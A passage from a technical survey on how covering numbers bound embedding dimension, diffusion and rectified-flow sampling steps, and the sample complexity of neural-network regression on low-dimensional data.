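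With biases, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The lower bound is unchanged, but for biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and light tails, the upper bound is $\sqrt D(\sqrt L + \sqrt{\log m})$. Far from the origin, the network behaves almost like one without biases. The proof shows this only outside a ball whose radius grows like $3^L$, so it has to cover the inside of that ball directly. This adds the $\sqrt L$ term, because the logarithm of $3^L$ is proportional to $L$.

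### What no embedding can avoid

Sudakov's inequality also helps bound from below the number of dimensions needed to embed a manifold while nearly preserving its distances. Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of ℝ^n*, consider any map from $M$ to $m$ dimensions, linear or not, that preserves all distances to within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$. By a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, such a map changes the Gaussian width $w(M)$ by at most the same factors. The image fits in an $m$-dimensional ball of radius about $\mathrm{diam}(M)$, whose Gaussian width is at most $\sqrt m$ times its radius. So $\sqrt m$ must be at least of order $w(M)/\mathrm{diam}(M)$.

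Combining this with their lower bound on covering numbers, Iwen and colleagues find that a manifold whose reach $\tau$ is small compared with its volume requires

$$m \ge C\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^2\frac{d\,\tau^2}{\mathrm{diam}(M)^2}\,\log\frac{(\mathrm{vol}(M)/\omega_d)^{1/d}}{4\tau}.$$

The volume and the reach appear in the lower bound in the same kind of logarithm as in Eftekhari and Wakin's upper bound for Gaussian matrices, so this logarithm is not an artefact of covering. The lower bound is weakened by the factor $\tau^2/\mathrm{diam}(M)^2$, which arises because the covering bound holds only at radii below half the reach, where Sudakov's inequality multiplies the entropy by a very small $r^2$. If the reach is a hundredth of the diameter, this factor alone makes the two bounds differ by a factor of 10,000.

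The lower bound also does not grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$. No lower bound for arbitrary maps could grow this way for every manifold, since a $d$-dimensional unit sphere fits into $d+1$ coordinates without distortion. A random Gaussian matrix, however, typically has distortion of about $\sqrt{d/m}$ on a flat $d$-dimensional space, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ projections.

For sparse vectors, the method gives a lower bound that matches what random matrices achieve, up to a constant. There are at least $(D/2s)^{s/4}$ vectors with $s/2$ equal non-zero entries that are all more than a fixed distance apart. Any map that roughly preserves their distances therefore needs on the order of $s\log(D/2s)$ dimensions.

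### Simulated manifolds

Asymptotic lower bounds give little information about the constants, and experiments on a given manifold are difficult because its reach and covering numbers are hard to compute. *Random projections of random manifolds* (Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli, 2016) avoids this problem by generating the manifolds at random. Each of the $D$ coordinates of a point is an independent smooth random function of $d$ intrinsic coordinates, with a chosen correlation length along each intrinsic coordinate. When $D$ is large, the distances between points and the angles between tangent planes are almost the same in every draw and follow simple formulas. The size of a manifold is then the number $V$ of correlation cells it contains, which is the product over all intrinsic coordinates of its extent divided by the correlation length.

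Their bound follows the usual division into long and short chords, with one cell of the manifold in place of each net point. It neglects fluctuations in the geometry, which are exponentially unlikely in $D$, and requires about

$$\frac{16}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log V + \log\frac1\delta + d\log\frac{9\sqrt3\,e\,D}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}\right)$$

projections. To compare it with Baraniuk and Wakin's theorem, which has constants of around 3,000, they estimated the reach and covering numbers of their manifolds in a way that favours the older result.

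In the simulations, $D$ was 1,000 and the number of projections ran from 4 to 200. For each setting, Lahiri and colleagues generated one manifold and 100 random projections and recorded the largest distortion of any chord. They then found the smallest number of projections that kept this distortion below 0.2 in 95 per cent of draws. The results fit

$$m \approx \frac{1.2\log V + 2.5\,d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

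The table shows what the three formulas give for a curve about 4.7 correlation lengths long.

| Formula, for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$ | Projections |
|---|---|
| Baraniuk and Wakin, estimated from below | 1.1 million |
| Lahiri and colleagues, bound | 6,700 |
| Lahiri and colleagues, fit to simulations | 110 |

The newer bound is more than 100 times smaller than the old one but still about 60 times larger than the simulated values. Both bounds exceed the 1,000 coordinates of the original space, so neither guarantees any compression here. With 10,000 coordinates, the newer bound would be about 7,600, which would guarantee some compression.

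Lahiri and colleagues trace the gap to two steps of the proof. The factor of 16 comes from covering the unit vectors of each tangent plane with a single net, which overestimates the distortion by a factor of 4 compared with random matrix theory. The $\log(D/\varepsilon)$ term, about 10 in their setting, comes from handling the points between net points. To cover all the tangent planes in a cell, the proof controls every plane within a small angle of the central one, including many that twist into parts of the $D$-dimensional space the manifold never enters. Verma's 2011 bound has no term in $D$, but its constants are as large as $2^{18}$ and it concerns only the lengths of curves. It would be smaller than the newer bound only above about $10^{36}$ coordinates.

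In a second series of simulations $D$ ranged from 200 to 20,000, and the fitted formula contains neither $D$ nor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It is a multiple of $d$ plus a multiple of $\log V$, the same form that a Gaussian width argument gives for a union of $V$ flat $d$-dimensional pieces. But the manifolds in the experiment are typical draws from a smooth distribution, and a simulation can check only finitely many chords, so the fit is not evidence about the worst manifold with the same $d$ and $V$.

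## Diffusion models: sampling steps that depend on intrinsic dimension

In the theory of diffusion models, the randomness comes from the noise that the model removes, rather than from a network's weights or a projection matrix as in the previous sections. The net covers the data, and the covering argument bounds the number of steps a model needs to generate a sample.

### Removing noise in steps

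A diffusion model generates new samples, such as images, that resemble its training data. For training, engineers mix a clean data point $x$ with Gaussian noise,

$$y_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\omega,$$

where $\omega$ consists of $D$ independent standard normal numbers. The number $a_t$ is close to 1 at $t=1$, where $y_t$ is almost clean, and close to 0 at $t=T$, where almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the clean point from the noisy one. The best possible estimate, $\hat x_t(y_t)$, is the *posterior mean*: the average of all clean points, weighted by their probability given $y_t$.

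To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise $y_T$ and works backwards to $y_1$. If $x$ were known, the distribution of $y_{t-1}$ given $y_t$ would be Gaussian with known mean and variance. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in 2020, draws $y_{t-1}$ from this Gaussian with the estimate $\hat x_t$ in place of $x$. Each step runs the network once, so the number of steps $T$ largely determines how much computation sampling takes.

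A step is exact if $y_t$ determines the clean point. Otherwise, the true distribution of $y_{t-1}$ is a mixture over all clean points compatible with $y_t$, and a single Gaussian only approximates it. The approximation improves when each step removes less noise, but this requires more steps.

Theorists measure the error of the final sample in two ways. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At a distance of 0.1, no test can distinguish a generated sample from a real one with more than 55 per cent accuracy. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The theorems compare the output with data that have a tiny amount of noise added, because the total variation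 distance between data on a manifold and samples slightly off it is 1, however close together they are.

For general data, the best bounds on the number of steps grow in proportion to $D$. For images of 150,528 values and a total variation distance of 0.1, they give about 1.5 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Practitioners need far fewer. In *Adapting to Unknown Low-Dimensional Structures in Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Li and Yan (2024) cite 50 steps for small CIFAR-10 images and 250 for ImageNet. They explain the difference by arguing that the number of steps depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data.

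### Dimension defined by a covering number

Li and Yan define this dimension by covering. Let $M$ be the support of the data, the smallest closed set that contains a data point with probability 1. It has intrinsic dimension $k$ if

$$\log N(M, r) \le C\,k\log T \qquad \text{at the radius } r = T^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants and $c$ is large. Since $\log(1/r) = c\log T$, the covering number may grow like a power of $1/r$ whose exponent is proportional to $k$. The diameter of $M$ may itself be as large as a power of $T$.

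The condition holds for any bounded part of a $k$-dimensional subspace. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models are optimally adaptive to unknown low dimensionality* (Huang, Wei and Chen, 2024) uses a nearly identical definition and shows that $k$-dimensional manifolds satisfy it if their volume is at most a power of $k$ and their reach is at least a negative power of $k$. The definition also includes sets of doubling dimension $k$, and vectors with $s$ non-zero coordinates out of $D$, for which $k$ is $s\log D$. A union of up to about $k^k$ such sets also satisfies it, which is roughly $10^{70}$ sets for $k = 43$.

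The torus of independent joints also satisfies the definition, despite its large volume. But for the one-dimensional curve through all the corners of a cube, $k$ is at least of order $D/\log T$.

Data may also lie off such a set by up to about $r$, but the proofs need $r$ to be below a small constant times $\sqrt{k\log T/D}\,/\,T$, which is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for $k = 43$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $D = 150{,}528$. If brightness runs from −1 to 1, changing one value of an 8-bit image by one level moves the image by 0.008, so every distinct image needs its own ball. If camera noise could shift each value independently by one level up or down, the metric entropy would exceed 165,000, and $k$ would be about 24,000 with $C = 1$.

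Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $k \approx 43$ for ImageNet, computed from distances between neighbouring images. These distances are far larger than $r$. The theorems require low intrinsic dimension at the scale of the noise that remains at the end of sampling, and an estimate at a larger scale does not establish that.

### Where the clean point can be

The bound on the number of steps relies on the fact that, given a noisy point, the clean point almost certainly lies in a region whose size depends on $k$ and not on $D$. Li and Yan's proof goes as follows, with $q = C_1 k\log T$ for a constant $C_1$ much larger than $C$.

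1. Cover $M$ with at most $T^{Ck}$ balls of radius $r$, and discard every ball that holds less than $e^{-q}$ of the probability. All discarded balls together hold at most $T^{Ck}e^{-q}$, which is negligible.
2. Fix two centres $p_i$ and $p_j$. The component of the noise $\omega$ along the line between them is a standard normal number, so it exceeds $\sqrt q$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-q/2}$. A union bound over at most $T^{2Ck}$ pairs shows that, with high probability, the component is below $\sqrt q$ for every pair at once.
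3. Suppose the clean point lies in the ball $B_i$ around $p_i$, and compare this ball with another, $B_j$. Measure the distance between their centres in units of the noise, $s = \sqrt{a_t/(1-a_t)}\,\|p_i - p_j\|$. By Bayes' rule and step 2, up to a small correction for the size of the balls,
$$\frac{P(B_j \mid y_t)}{P(B_i \mid y_t)} \le \frac{P(B_j)}{P(B_i)}\,\exp\left(s\sqrt q - \frac{s^2}{2}\right).$$
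4. Since $P(B_i)$ is at least $e^{-q}$, the right side is at most $P(B_j)\exp(q + s\sqrt q - s^2/2)$. For $s \ge 4\sqrt q$ this is at most $P(B_j)\,e^{-3q}$, so all balls this far away have a total probability of at most $e^{-3q}$.

Given $y_t$, the clean point therefore lies within a distance of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}\;\sqrt{k\log T}$$

of $p_i$, except with negligible probability. The union bound has to cover all pairs because the sampler does not know which ball contains the clean point, and any other ball could be the competitor.

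The noise vector has length close to $\sqrt D$, or 388 in the image example, while $\sqrt{k\log T}$ is about 17 for $k = 43$ and $T = 1{,}000$. Most of the noise lowers the likelihood of every ball by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio and so has no effect. Only the noise components along differences between centres make it harder to tell clean points apart.

The ambient dimension still limits the radius of the net. Moving from the centre of a ball to another point in it can change the inner product with the noise by $r\sqrt D$, so $r$ has to shrink as $D$ grows. This introduces a factor of at most $\log D$. Li and Yan absorb it by replacing $k$ with $k + \log D$, and Huang and colleagues assume that $D$ is at most a power of $k$. For the images, $D$ is about $43^{3.2}$.

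### Adding up the errors

Write $S_t = a_t/(1-a_t)$ for the signal-to-noise ratio and $V_t$ for the mean squared distance between the clean point and the estimate $\hat x_t$. Replacing the mixture by a single Gaussian in one step costs a KL divergence of at most

$$\tfrac12\,(S_{t-1} - S_t)\,V_t.$$

By the confinement argument, $V_t$ is at most of order $k\log T/S_t$. Over the run, $S_t$ has to rise from a negative power of $T$ to a positive one, so a good schedule raises it by a factor of about $1 + \log T/T$ in each step. Each step then contributes at most about $k\log^2 T/T$. The total over $T$ steps is at most about $k\log^2 T$, which does not shrink as $T$ grows.

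Li and Yan get a better bound by comparing the two densities directly. For typical noisy points, the ratio of the densities differs from 1 by at most about $k^2\log^3T/T$. Both densities integrate to 1, so the first-order differences cancel in the KL divergence and only their squares remain, about $k^4\log^6T/T^2$ per step. Summed over the $T$ steps, the KL divergence is of order $k^4/T$ up to logarithms, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most of order $k^2/\sqrt T$, and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $k^4/\varepsilon^2$ steps. This was the first bound for DDPM without a power of $D$, but for $k = 43$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it requires 340 million steps, while the general bound requires 1.5 million.

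Huang and colleagues reduce the fourth power to the first. They show that DDPM solves a continuous-time equation exactly, except that it keeps the estimate $\hat x_t$ fixed during each step. The error of a step then depends only on how far the best estimate would have moved in the meantime. The expected square of this movement is the drop in uncertainty, $V_t - V_{t-1}$, so the cost of a step is at most

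$$\tfrac12\,(S_{t-1} - S_t)\,(V_t - V_{t-1}).$$

While $S_t$ doubles, $V_t$ can fall by at most its own size, which is of order $k\log T/S_t$. The steps within one doubling therefore contribute at most about $k\log^2T/T$ to the KL divergence. There are of order $\log T$ doublings, so the KL divergence of the whole run is of order $k\log^3T/T$, and about $k/\varepsilon^2$ steps bring it down to $\varepsilon^2$.

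Two other groups studied smooth manifolds at about the same time in 2024. According to Huang and colleagues, Azangulov, Deligiannidis and Rousseau proved a bound on the number of steps that scales as $k^3$, and Potaptchik, Azangulov and Deligiannidis then proved one linear in $k$, two weeks before Huang and colleagues' own result. Potaptchik et al. assumed that the manifold has diameter below 1 and that the density is bounded above and below, whereas the covering argument needs no condition on the density.

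Huang and colleagues call the linear dependence on $k$ optimal because some distributions, such as a standard Gaussian on a $k$-dimensional subspace, have a KL error that grows in proportion to the dimension. But the Gaussian's error also falls like $1/T^2$, up to logarithms, so about $\sqrt k/\varepsilon$ steps are enough for it.

Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *Low-dimensional adaptation of diffusion models*, improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$. Bounding the total variation distance through the KL divergence requires taking a square root, which turns $k/T$ into $\sqrt{k/T}$. They instead bound the total variation distance step by step and obtain $k\log^3T/T$, or about $k/\varepsilon$ steps. The same rate holds for the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), a sampler that adds no fresh noise. This was the first theorem to show that DDIM adapts to low dimension.

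For $k = 43$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 430 steps, which is close to practice only because it omits the logarithms. With $\log^3 T$ included and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 1.2 million steps. At 250 steps the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

### Directions that contain no data

The proofs above use the original DDPM coefficients, which set how far each step moves towards the estimate and how much fresh noise it adds. These coefficients are exact in every direction perpendicular to the data, where the clean coordinate is constant, the estimate equals that constant, and the noise shrinks at the right rate.

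A common alternative adds slightly more fresh noise at each step. The variance of the remaining noise is then too large by a relative amount of order $\log T/T$ in every direction without data. An excess of 1 per cent would be invisible in an image because the remaining noise is tiny. But a statistical test can combine the evidence from all coordinates, and with 150,528 coordinates, an excess of 1 per cent in each gives a total variation distance of 0.83.

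Li and Yan prove that, for a Gaussian on a $k$-dimensional subspace, any departure from the original coefficients adds a KL divergence proportional to $D$ at each step, though the sum of these divergences is only an upper bound on the final error. In their simulations with $k = 8$ and $D$ between 10 and 1,000, the error did not depend on $D$ with the original coefficients but grew with $D$ under the alternative. Liang and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for the total variation error of a single step. They also find a family of coefficients, including DDPM's, that avoids this dependence on $D$ and keeps the rate $k/\varepsilon$.

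Cai, Jiao and Li (2026) show in *Diffusion Models Adapt to Low-Dimensional Structure Under Flexible Coefficient Choices* that samplers with other coefficients fail only in that they approach the data distribution with a slightly different noise level. Measured against the distribution at that noise level, they need about $k/\varepsilon$ steps to reach total variation error $\varepsilon$. The theorem covers both common versions of DDPM, samplers that learn the variance from data, and others whose variance stays close enough to the original. Changing the noise schedule and rescaling the output removes the difference in noise level, so the same rate holds against the original target.

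The lower bounds still hold because they compare the output with the original noise level. On CIFAR-10 images, Cai and colleagues found that the noisier alternative needed about twice as many steps to match the quality of the original.

It matters more which quantity the sampler holds fixed within a step. Many samplers work with the *score*, the gradient of the log density of $y_t$, which equals $(\sqrt{a_t}\,\hat x_t - y_t)/(1-a_t)$, where $\hat x_t$ is the posterior mean. The score includes the noisy point $y_t$, which has noise in all $D$ directions. Pang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Forward-Evolution Error Analysis and Adaptive Design for Matrix-Valued Diffusion Models*, analyse fixing the score and fixing only the posterior mean, for noise whose strength may differ between directions. For a KL divergence of $\varepsilon^2$, their bound is about $D/\varepsilon^2$ steps with the score fixed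 and about $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ with only the posterior mean fixed. Their covering estimate measures distances separately by direction, to match the noise.

### Rectified flow

Rectified flow, used in recent image generators such as Flux, mixes data and noise along a straight line, $z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\omega$, from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. The sampler is deterministic and moves with velocity $(\hat x_t - z_t)/(1-t)$, where $\hat x_t$ is again the posterior mean. Roy, Rinaldo and Sarkar (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow*, prove that it too needs about $k/\varepsilon$ steps for error $\varepsilon$ in total variation, if the time steps are short near both ends.

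The condition, which DDPM schedules satisfy, is that the signal-to-noise ratio changes by only a small factor in each step. Equal time steps violate it at the start, because going from $t = 1/T$ to $t = 2/T$ roughly quadruples the ratio. Roy and colleagues use a first step of $1/\max(T, D)$, increase the time points geometrically until $t = 1/2$, and mirror them over the second half. With 250 steps and $D = 150{,}528$, each time point in the first half is about 9.5 per cent later than the one before.

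Their simulations with a Gaussian on an 8-dimensional subspace show a lower total variation error for this schedule than for equal steps when $D$ is large. The error's growth with $D$ probably comes from the different noise levels at which the two schedules stop rather than from the step size, since for this target a step of any length is exact in the directions without data.

The differences on real images are small. On handwritten digits, a standard image-quality score (lower is better) was 6.1 for the new schedule and 6.4 for equal steps, with a spread of 0.7 between runs. With Flux, images generated using the new schedule matched their text prompts slightly better but had more spelling errors in rendered text.

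| Theorem | Sampler | Error measure | Steps, up to logarithms | For $k=43$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yan | DDPM | total variation $\varepsilon$ | $k^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 340 million |
| Huang and colleagues | DDPM | KL $\varepsilon^2$ | $k/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,300 |
| Liang and colleagues | DDPM and DDIM | total variation $\varepsilon$ | $k/\varepsilon$ | 430 |
| Cai and colleagues | many coefficient choices | total variation $\varepsilon$, adjusted noise level | $k/\varepsilon$ | 430 |
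| Roy and colleagues | rectified flow | total variation $\varepsilon$ | $k/\varepsilon$ | 430 |
| Pang and colleagues | direction-dependent noise | KL $\varepsilon^2$ | $k/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,300 |

### The learned estimate

All these step counts assume that the network estimates the clean point accurately. For DDPM, the total variation bound of Liang and colleagues includes a term proportional to the root-mean-square error of the estimate, measured in units of the noise and averaged over the steps. In the same units, the clean point is uncertain by up to about $\sqrt{k\log T}$, so the network has to locate the centre of the region of possible clean points to within a small fraction of its size. The error is an average over noisy data, so the estimate may be poor at rare inputs.

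For the deterministic samplers DDIM and rectified flow, the theorems also require accurate first derivatives of the learned function and control of some second derivatives, because no fresh noise smooths out earlier errors. Roy and colleagues show that a version of rectified flow with added noise is equivalent to DDPM after a change of time and scale, and that it needs only the mean-square condition.

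A covering bound on the data also helps when the estimate has to be learned. Liang and colleagues construct an estimate without a neural network, essentially by averaging the training samples with weights that decrease with distance from the noisy point. The number of samples needed is exponential in $k$ but not in $D$. For DDPM, the squared error depends on the ambient dimension only through logarithms and a factor of at most $D^{2/(Ck+2)}$, which is about 1.7 for the images if $C = 1$. Earlier guarantees for data on manifolds contained terms of order $D$ to a power proportional to $k$.

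## When the training samples must form the cover

The number of steps a diffusion model needs grows linearly with the intrinsic dimension, but the number of training samples needed to learn its estimate grows exponentially. The same contrast appears throughout neural-network theory. When the randomness is in the weights or the noise, the net is used only in the proof, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number. Training data, however, give the target function's values only at the training inputs. Accuracy at every input therefore requires a sample near every input, so the samples themselves must form the net, and there must be at least as many of them as the covering number.

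A volume comparison shows that covering the unit ball in $d$ dimensions takes at least $(1/r)^d$ balls of radius $r$. If this lower bound were exact, $r = 0.1$ would give the following counts. The neuron counts are for the cosine network of the first section, which uses 800 neurons per unit of metric entropy.

| | $d = 10$ | $d = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Metric entropy | 23 | 92 |
| Neurons | 18,400 | 73,700 |
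| Training samples | $10^{10}$ | $10^{40}$ |

The ImageNet challenge supplied 1.2 million images, a number that *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, compares with theoretical sample counts. That many points can form a net of radius 0.1 for a unit ball only if the ball has at most six dimensions. However well the points are placed, some point of the ball is at least 0.25 from all of them in ten dimensions, and at least 0.70 in forty.

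### A random sample in every cell

Random samples cover less efficiently than well-placed ones. Assign every point of $M$ to its nearest net point, which divides $M$ into $N$ cells, and let each cell have probability at least $q$. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss a given cell is at most $(1-q)^n \le e^{-qn}$. By a union bound over the cells, every cell contains a sample with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

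$$n \ge \frac{1}{q}\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

If the cells are equally likely, $q = 1/N$ and the count is $N\log(N/\delta)$. The union bound still contributes only a logarithmic factor. The factor $N$ appears because each sample lands in a given cell with probability $1/N$.

This is the *coupon collector's problem*, named after someone who buys packets with random coupons until the set is complete. The logarithmic factor is necessary because the last few cells are not filled until about $N\log N$ draws. After $N$ draws, about 37 per cent of the cells are still empty, and after $3N$ draws, about 5 per cent are.

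Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, found the exact limit for uniform samples on a smooth closed manifold. For large $n$, the expected distance from the samples to the point of $M$ farthest from them is close to

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\omega_d}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Reducing this distance to 0.1 on the unit circle takes between 150 and 200 random points, compared with 32 well-placed points. On the 10-dimensional sphere of the image example, it takes about 2.3 trillion random points. In the same example, 176,000 random features were enough to control the kernel error at every pair of inputs, even though the proof used a net more than a thousand times finer.

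Uniform sampling is the favourable case. If one region has a thousandth of the average density, it takes about a thousand times as many samples to put one in each of its cells. A learner judged by its average error can ignore such regions. After $n$ samples, the expected total probability of the empty cells is the sum of $q_i(1-q_i)^n$ over all $N$ cells, where $q_i$ is the probability of cell $i$. Each term is at most $1/(en)$, so the sum is at most $N/(en)$. For any distribution, $37N$ samples therefore leave less than 1 per cent of the probability in empty cells on average.

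### Copying the nearest label

Once every cell contains a sample, a nearest-neighbor predictor achieves a uniform guarantee without training. Suppose the target $f$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the labels are exact. For an input $x$, the predictor returns the label of the nearest sample, which is at most $2r$ away, so the error is at most $2\Lambda r$ at every point of $M$.

An error of $\varepsilon$ requires $r = \varepsilon/(2\Lambda)$, so doubling $\Lambda$ multiplies the number of cells by about $2^d$, which is 1,024 for $d = 10$. For random features, doubling $\Lambda$ only added about $555\,d$ units to the width, so a crude estimate of the slope matters much less there.

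No learning rule can avoid the exponential sample count if it must work for every Lipschitz target. Take a largest packing of $M$ at distance $2\varepsilon/\Lambda$. At each packing point $p$, place a cone $\max(0, \varepsilon - \Lambda\|x-p\|)$ of height $\varepsilon$, pointing either up or down. The cones do not overlap, and every choice of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. If a cone contains no sample, the labels are the same whether it points up or down, so the prediction at $p$ is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ for one of the two targets. For the 10-dimensional unit ball with $\Lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, there are at least $10^{10}$ cones, so guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least $10^{10}$ samples.

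### Counting functions

The cones also give a lower bound on the metric entropy of the class of Lipschitz functions. $P$ cones give $2^P$ functions, one for each choice of directions, and any two of these functions differ by $2\varepsilon$ somewhere. A net of functions with accuracy finer than $\varepsilon$ at every input must therefore have at least $2^P$ members, so the metric entropy is at least $P\log 2$, which is of order $(\Lambda/\varepsilon)^d$. An upper bound of the same order comes from recording each function's value, rounded to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, at the points of a net of inputs of radius $\varepsilon/\Lambda$. Values at neighbouring points differ by only a few multiples of $\varepsilon$, so a few bits per point are enough.

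Storing an arbitrary Lipschitz function to within 0.05 thus takes at least $10^{10}$ bits (1.25 gigabytes) on the 10-dimensional ball and $10^{40}$ bits on the 40-dimensional ball. A union bound over functions depends only on the logarithm of their number, but that number is exponential in the covering number of $M$, so the bound still contains the full covering number.

A given network can compute far fewer functions. Bubeck and Sellke cover the weights, which bounds the metric entropy of a class of networks with $p$ parameters by order $p\log(1/r)$ at accuracy $r$, where the logarithm also depends on the size of the parameters. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for networks of fixed depth. A class of networks that approximates every Lipschitz function on $M$ to within $\varepsilon$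 must have at least the metric entropy of those functions, so $p$ must grow like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, up to logarithms, unless the parameters are extremely large or precise.

Li and colleagues show that this exception occurs. On the $d$-dimensional unit cube, they consider networks of width $m$ that store each parameter in $B$ binary digits, so the network holds on the order of $m^2B$ bits. For targets that satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|x-y\|^b$ with $b \le 1$, the best possible average error is of order $(m^2B)^{-b/d}$. With a specially designed activation function, networks reach this error for every combination of width and precision, including networks of fixed size whose parameters have many digits. In ReLU networks, added precision can make up for smaller width only up to a limit.

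### The best rate for noisy data

With noisy labels, copying one neighbour also copies its noise. Suppose that $n$ samples have labels $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$ and that $f$ has smoothness $b$. For $b \le 1$ this is the condition above, and for larger $b$ the function has derivatives up to an order just below $b$, with the highest ones satisfying a similar condition. The learner picks the network in a class $\mathcal F$ with the smallest squared error on the samples. Its expected squared error is then at most of order

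$$(\text{smallest error of any network in } \mathcal F)^2 + \frac{\log N(\mathcal F)}{n},$$

where $N(\mathcal F)$ is the covering number of the class at an accuracy of about $1/n$.

The second term comes from a union bound over the networks in the net. A network with expected squared error $t$ can fit the samples better than a nearly correct one only by chance, because of the noise. This has probability at most about $e^{-cnt}$, where the constant $c$ depends on the noise. It is therefore unlikely that any network in the net with expected squared error well above $\log N(\mathcal F)/n$ fits the samples better than the nearly correct one.

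A larger network lowers the first term and raises the second. To approximate $f$, cover $M$ with cells of radius $r$ and use a separate polynomial on each. This takes a fixed number of parameters per cell, so $p$ is of order $r^{-d}$, and the error is of order $r^b$, or $p^{-b/d}$. Up to logarithms, the total is smallest when

$$p^{-2b/d} = \frac{p}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = n^{d/(2b+d)} \quad\text{and the squared error is } n^{-2b/(2b+d)}.$$

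At this balance, each cell receives about $n/p$ samples, enough to average the noise down to the approximation error. For $b = 1$, $d = 10$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, there are $10^{10}$ cells with 100 samples each, or $10^{12}$ samples in total, ignoring constants.

The table shows how many times more samples it takes to halve the squared error.

| Smoothness | $d = 10$ | $d = 40$ | $D = 150{,}528$ |
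|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 64 | 2.1 million | about $10^{22{,}657}$ |
| $b = 5$ | 4 | 32 | about $10^{4{,}532}$ |

Only the ratio of dimension to smoothness matters, so a very smooth target can compensate for a moderately high dimension. For an input with 150,528 pixel values, the smoothness would have to be in the thousands.

### ReLU networks on low-dimensional data

ReLU networks reach this rate with the intrinsic dimension in the exponent. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, assume only that the inputs lie on a set of Minkowski dimension below $d$, which may be a fractal. They prove a squared error of order $n^{-2b/(2b+d)}\log^2 n$ for networks of constant depth with about $n^{d/(2b+d)}$ parameters. They also show that no method has a better worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

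Nakada and Imaizumi's proof covers the data with small cubes and gives each cube a small subnetwork. The subnetwork computes a polynomial approximation of the target on its cube and fades to zero just outside. Adding neighbouring subnetworks directly would accumulate errors where they overlap, so the proof sorts the cubes into groups in which no two cubes touch, adds the subnetworks within each group, and takes the maximum over the groups. The number of groups depends only on $D$, so the depth stays constant, whereas the obvious way of avoiding the accumulated errors would make it grow.

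Nearest-neighbour and kernel regression also achieve this rate on low-dimensional data, but the known results for them require a smooth manifold or a distribution that satisfies a doubling condition. In Nakada and Imaizumi's simulations, with inputs on spheres in 128-dimensional space, a four-layer network's error fell faster with sample size on spheres of dimension 4 and 16 than on those of dimension 64 and 100.

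The ambient dimension $D$ remains in the constants. *Low dimensional approximation and generalization of multivariate functions on smooth manifolds* (Labate and Shi, 2024) compares how earlier error bounds depend on $D$. Solving those bounds for the number of parameters gives the factors in the table below. In the image example with $d = 10$, $D^d$ is about $6 \times 10^{51}$.

| Result | Data | Dimension in the exponent | Factor from $D$ in the number of parameters |
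|---|---|---|---|
| Nakada and Imaizumi | set of Minkowski dimension below $d$ | $d$ | $D^d$ |
| Minshuo Chen and co-authors | smooth manifold | $d$ | $D\log D$ |
| Labate and Shi | smooth manifold | about $19{,}872\,d$ for a unit sphere | none after the input layer |

Smoothness reduces the factor from $D^d$ to $D\log D$. Labate and Shi remove this factor by first projecting the manifold into fewer dimensions with almost no distortion, as in the earlier section on random projections. But the number of dimensions after projection then replaces $d$ in the exponent. For a 10-dimensional sphere, that number is about 199,000, which is more than the number of pixels. Labate and Shi say their estimate is useful only when $D$ is much larger than $d$ and that the constant can probably be improved.

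All these theorems bound the average error, over the data distribution, of the network with the smallest training error, which gradient descent may not find. Because they bound only an average, Zhang and colleagues can weaken the assumption that the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. They cover only a region that holds all but a small share of the probability, and define the *effective Minkowski dimension* from the covering number of that region. A Gaussian distribution in $D$ dimensions has Minkowski dimension $D$, but if its variances decay exponentially from one direction to the next, its effective dimension is only of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The network may be wrong anywhere outside the region, so the result is not a uniform guarantee.

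Some error bounds depend explicitly on the number of parameters but not on the dimension of the data. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) studies a family of generative models that includes rectified flow. For $p$ parameters and $n$ samples, it proves a squared error of order $p/n$, up to logarithms, plus a floor set by the approximation error of the best network in the class. The dimension of the data matters again when $p$ must grow to lower that floor.

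### A bound that covers the inputs

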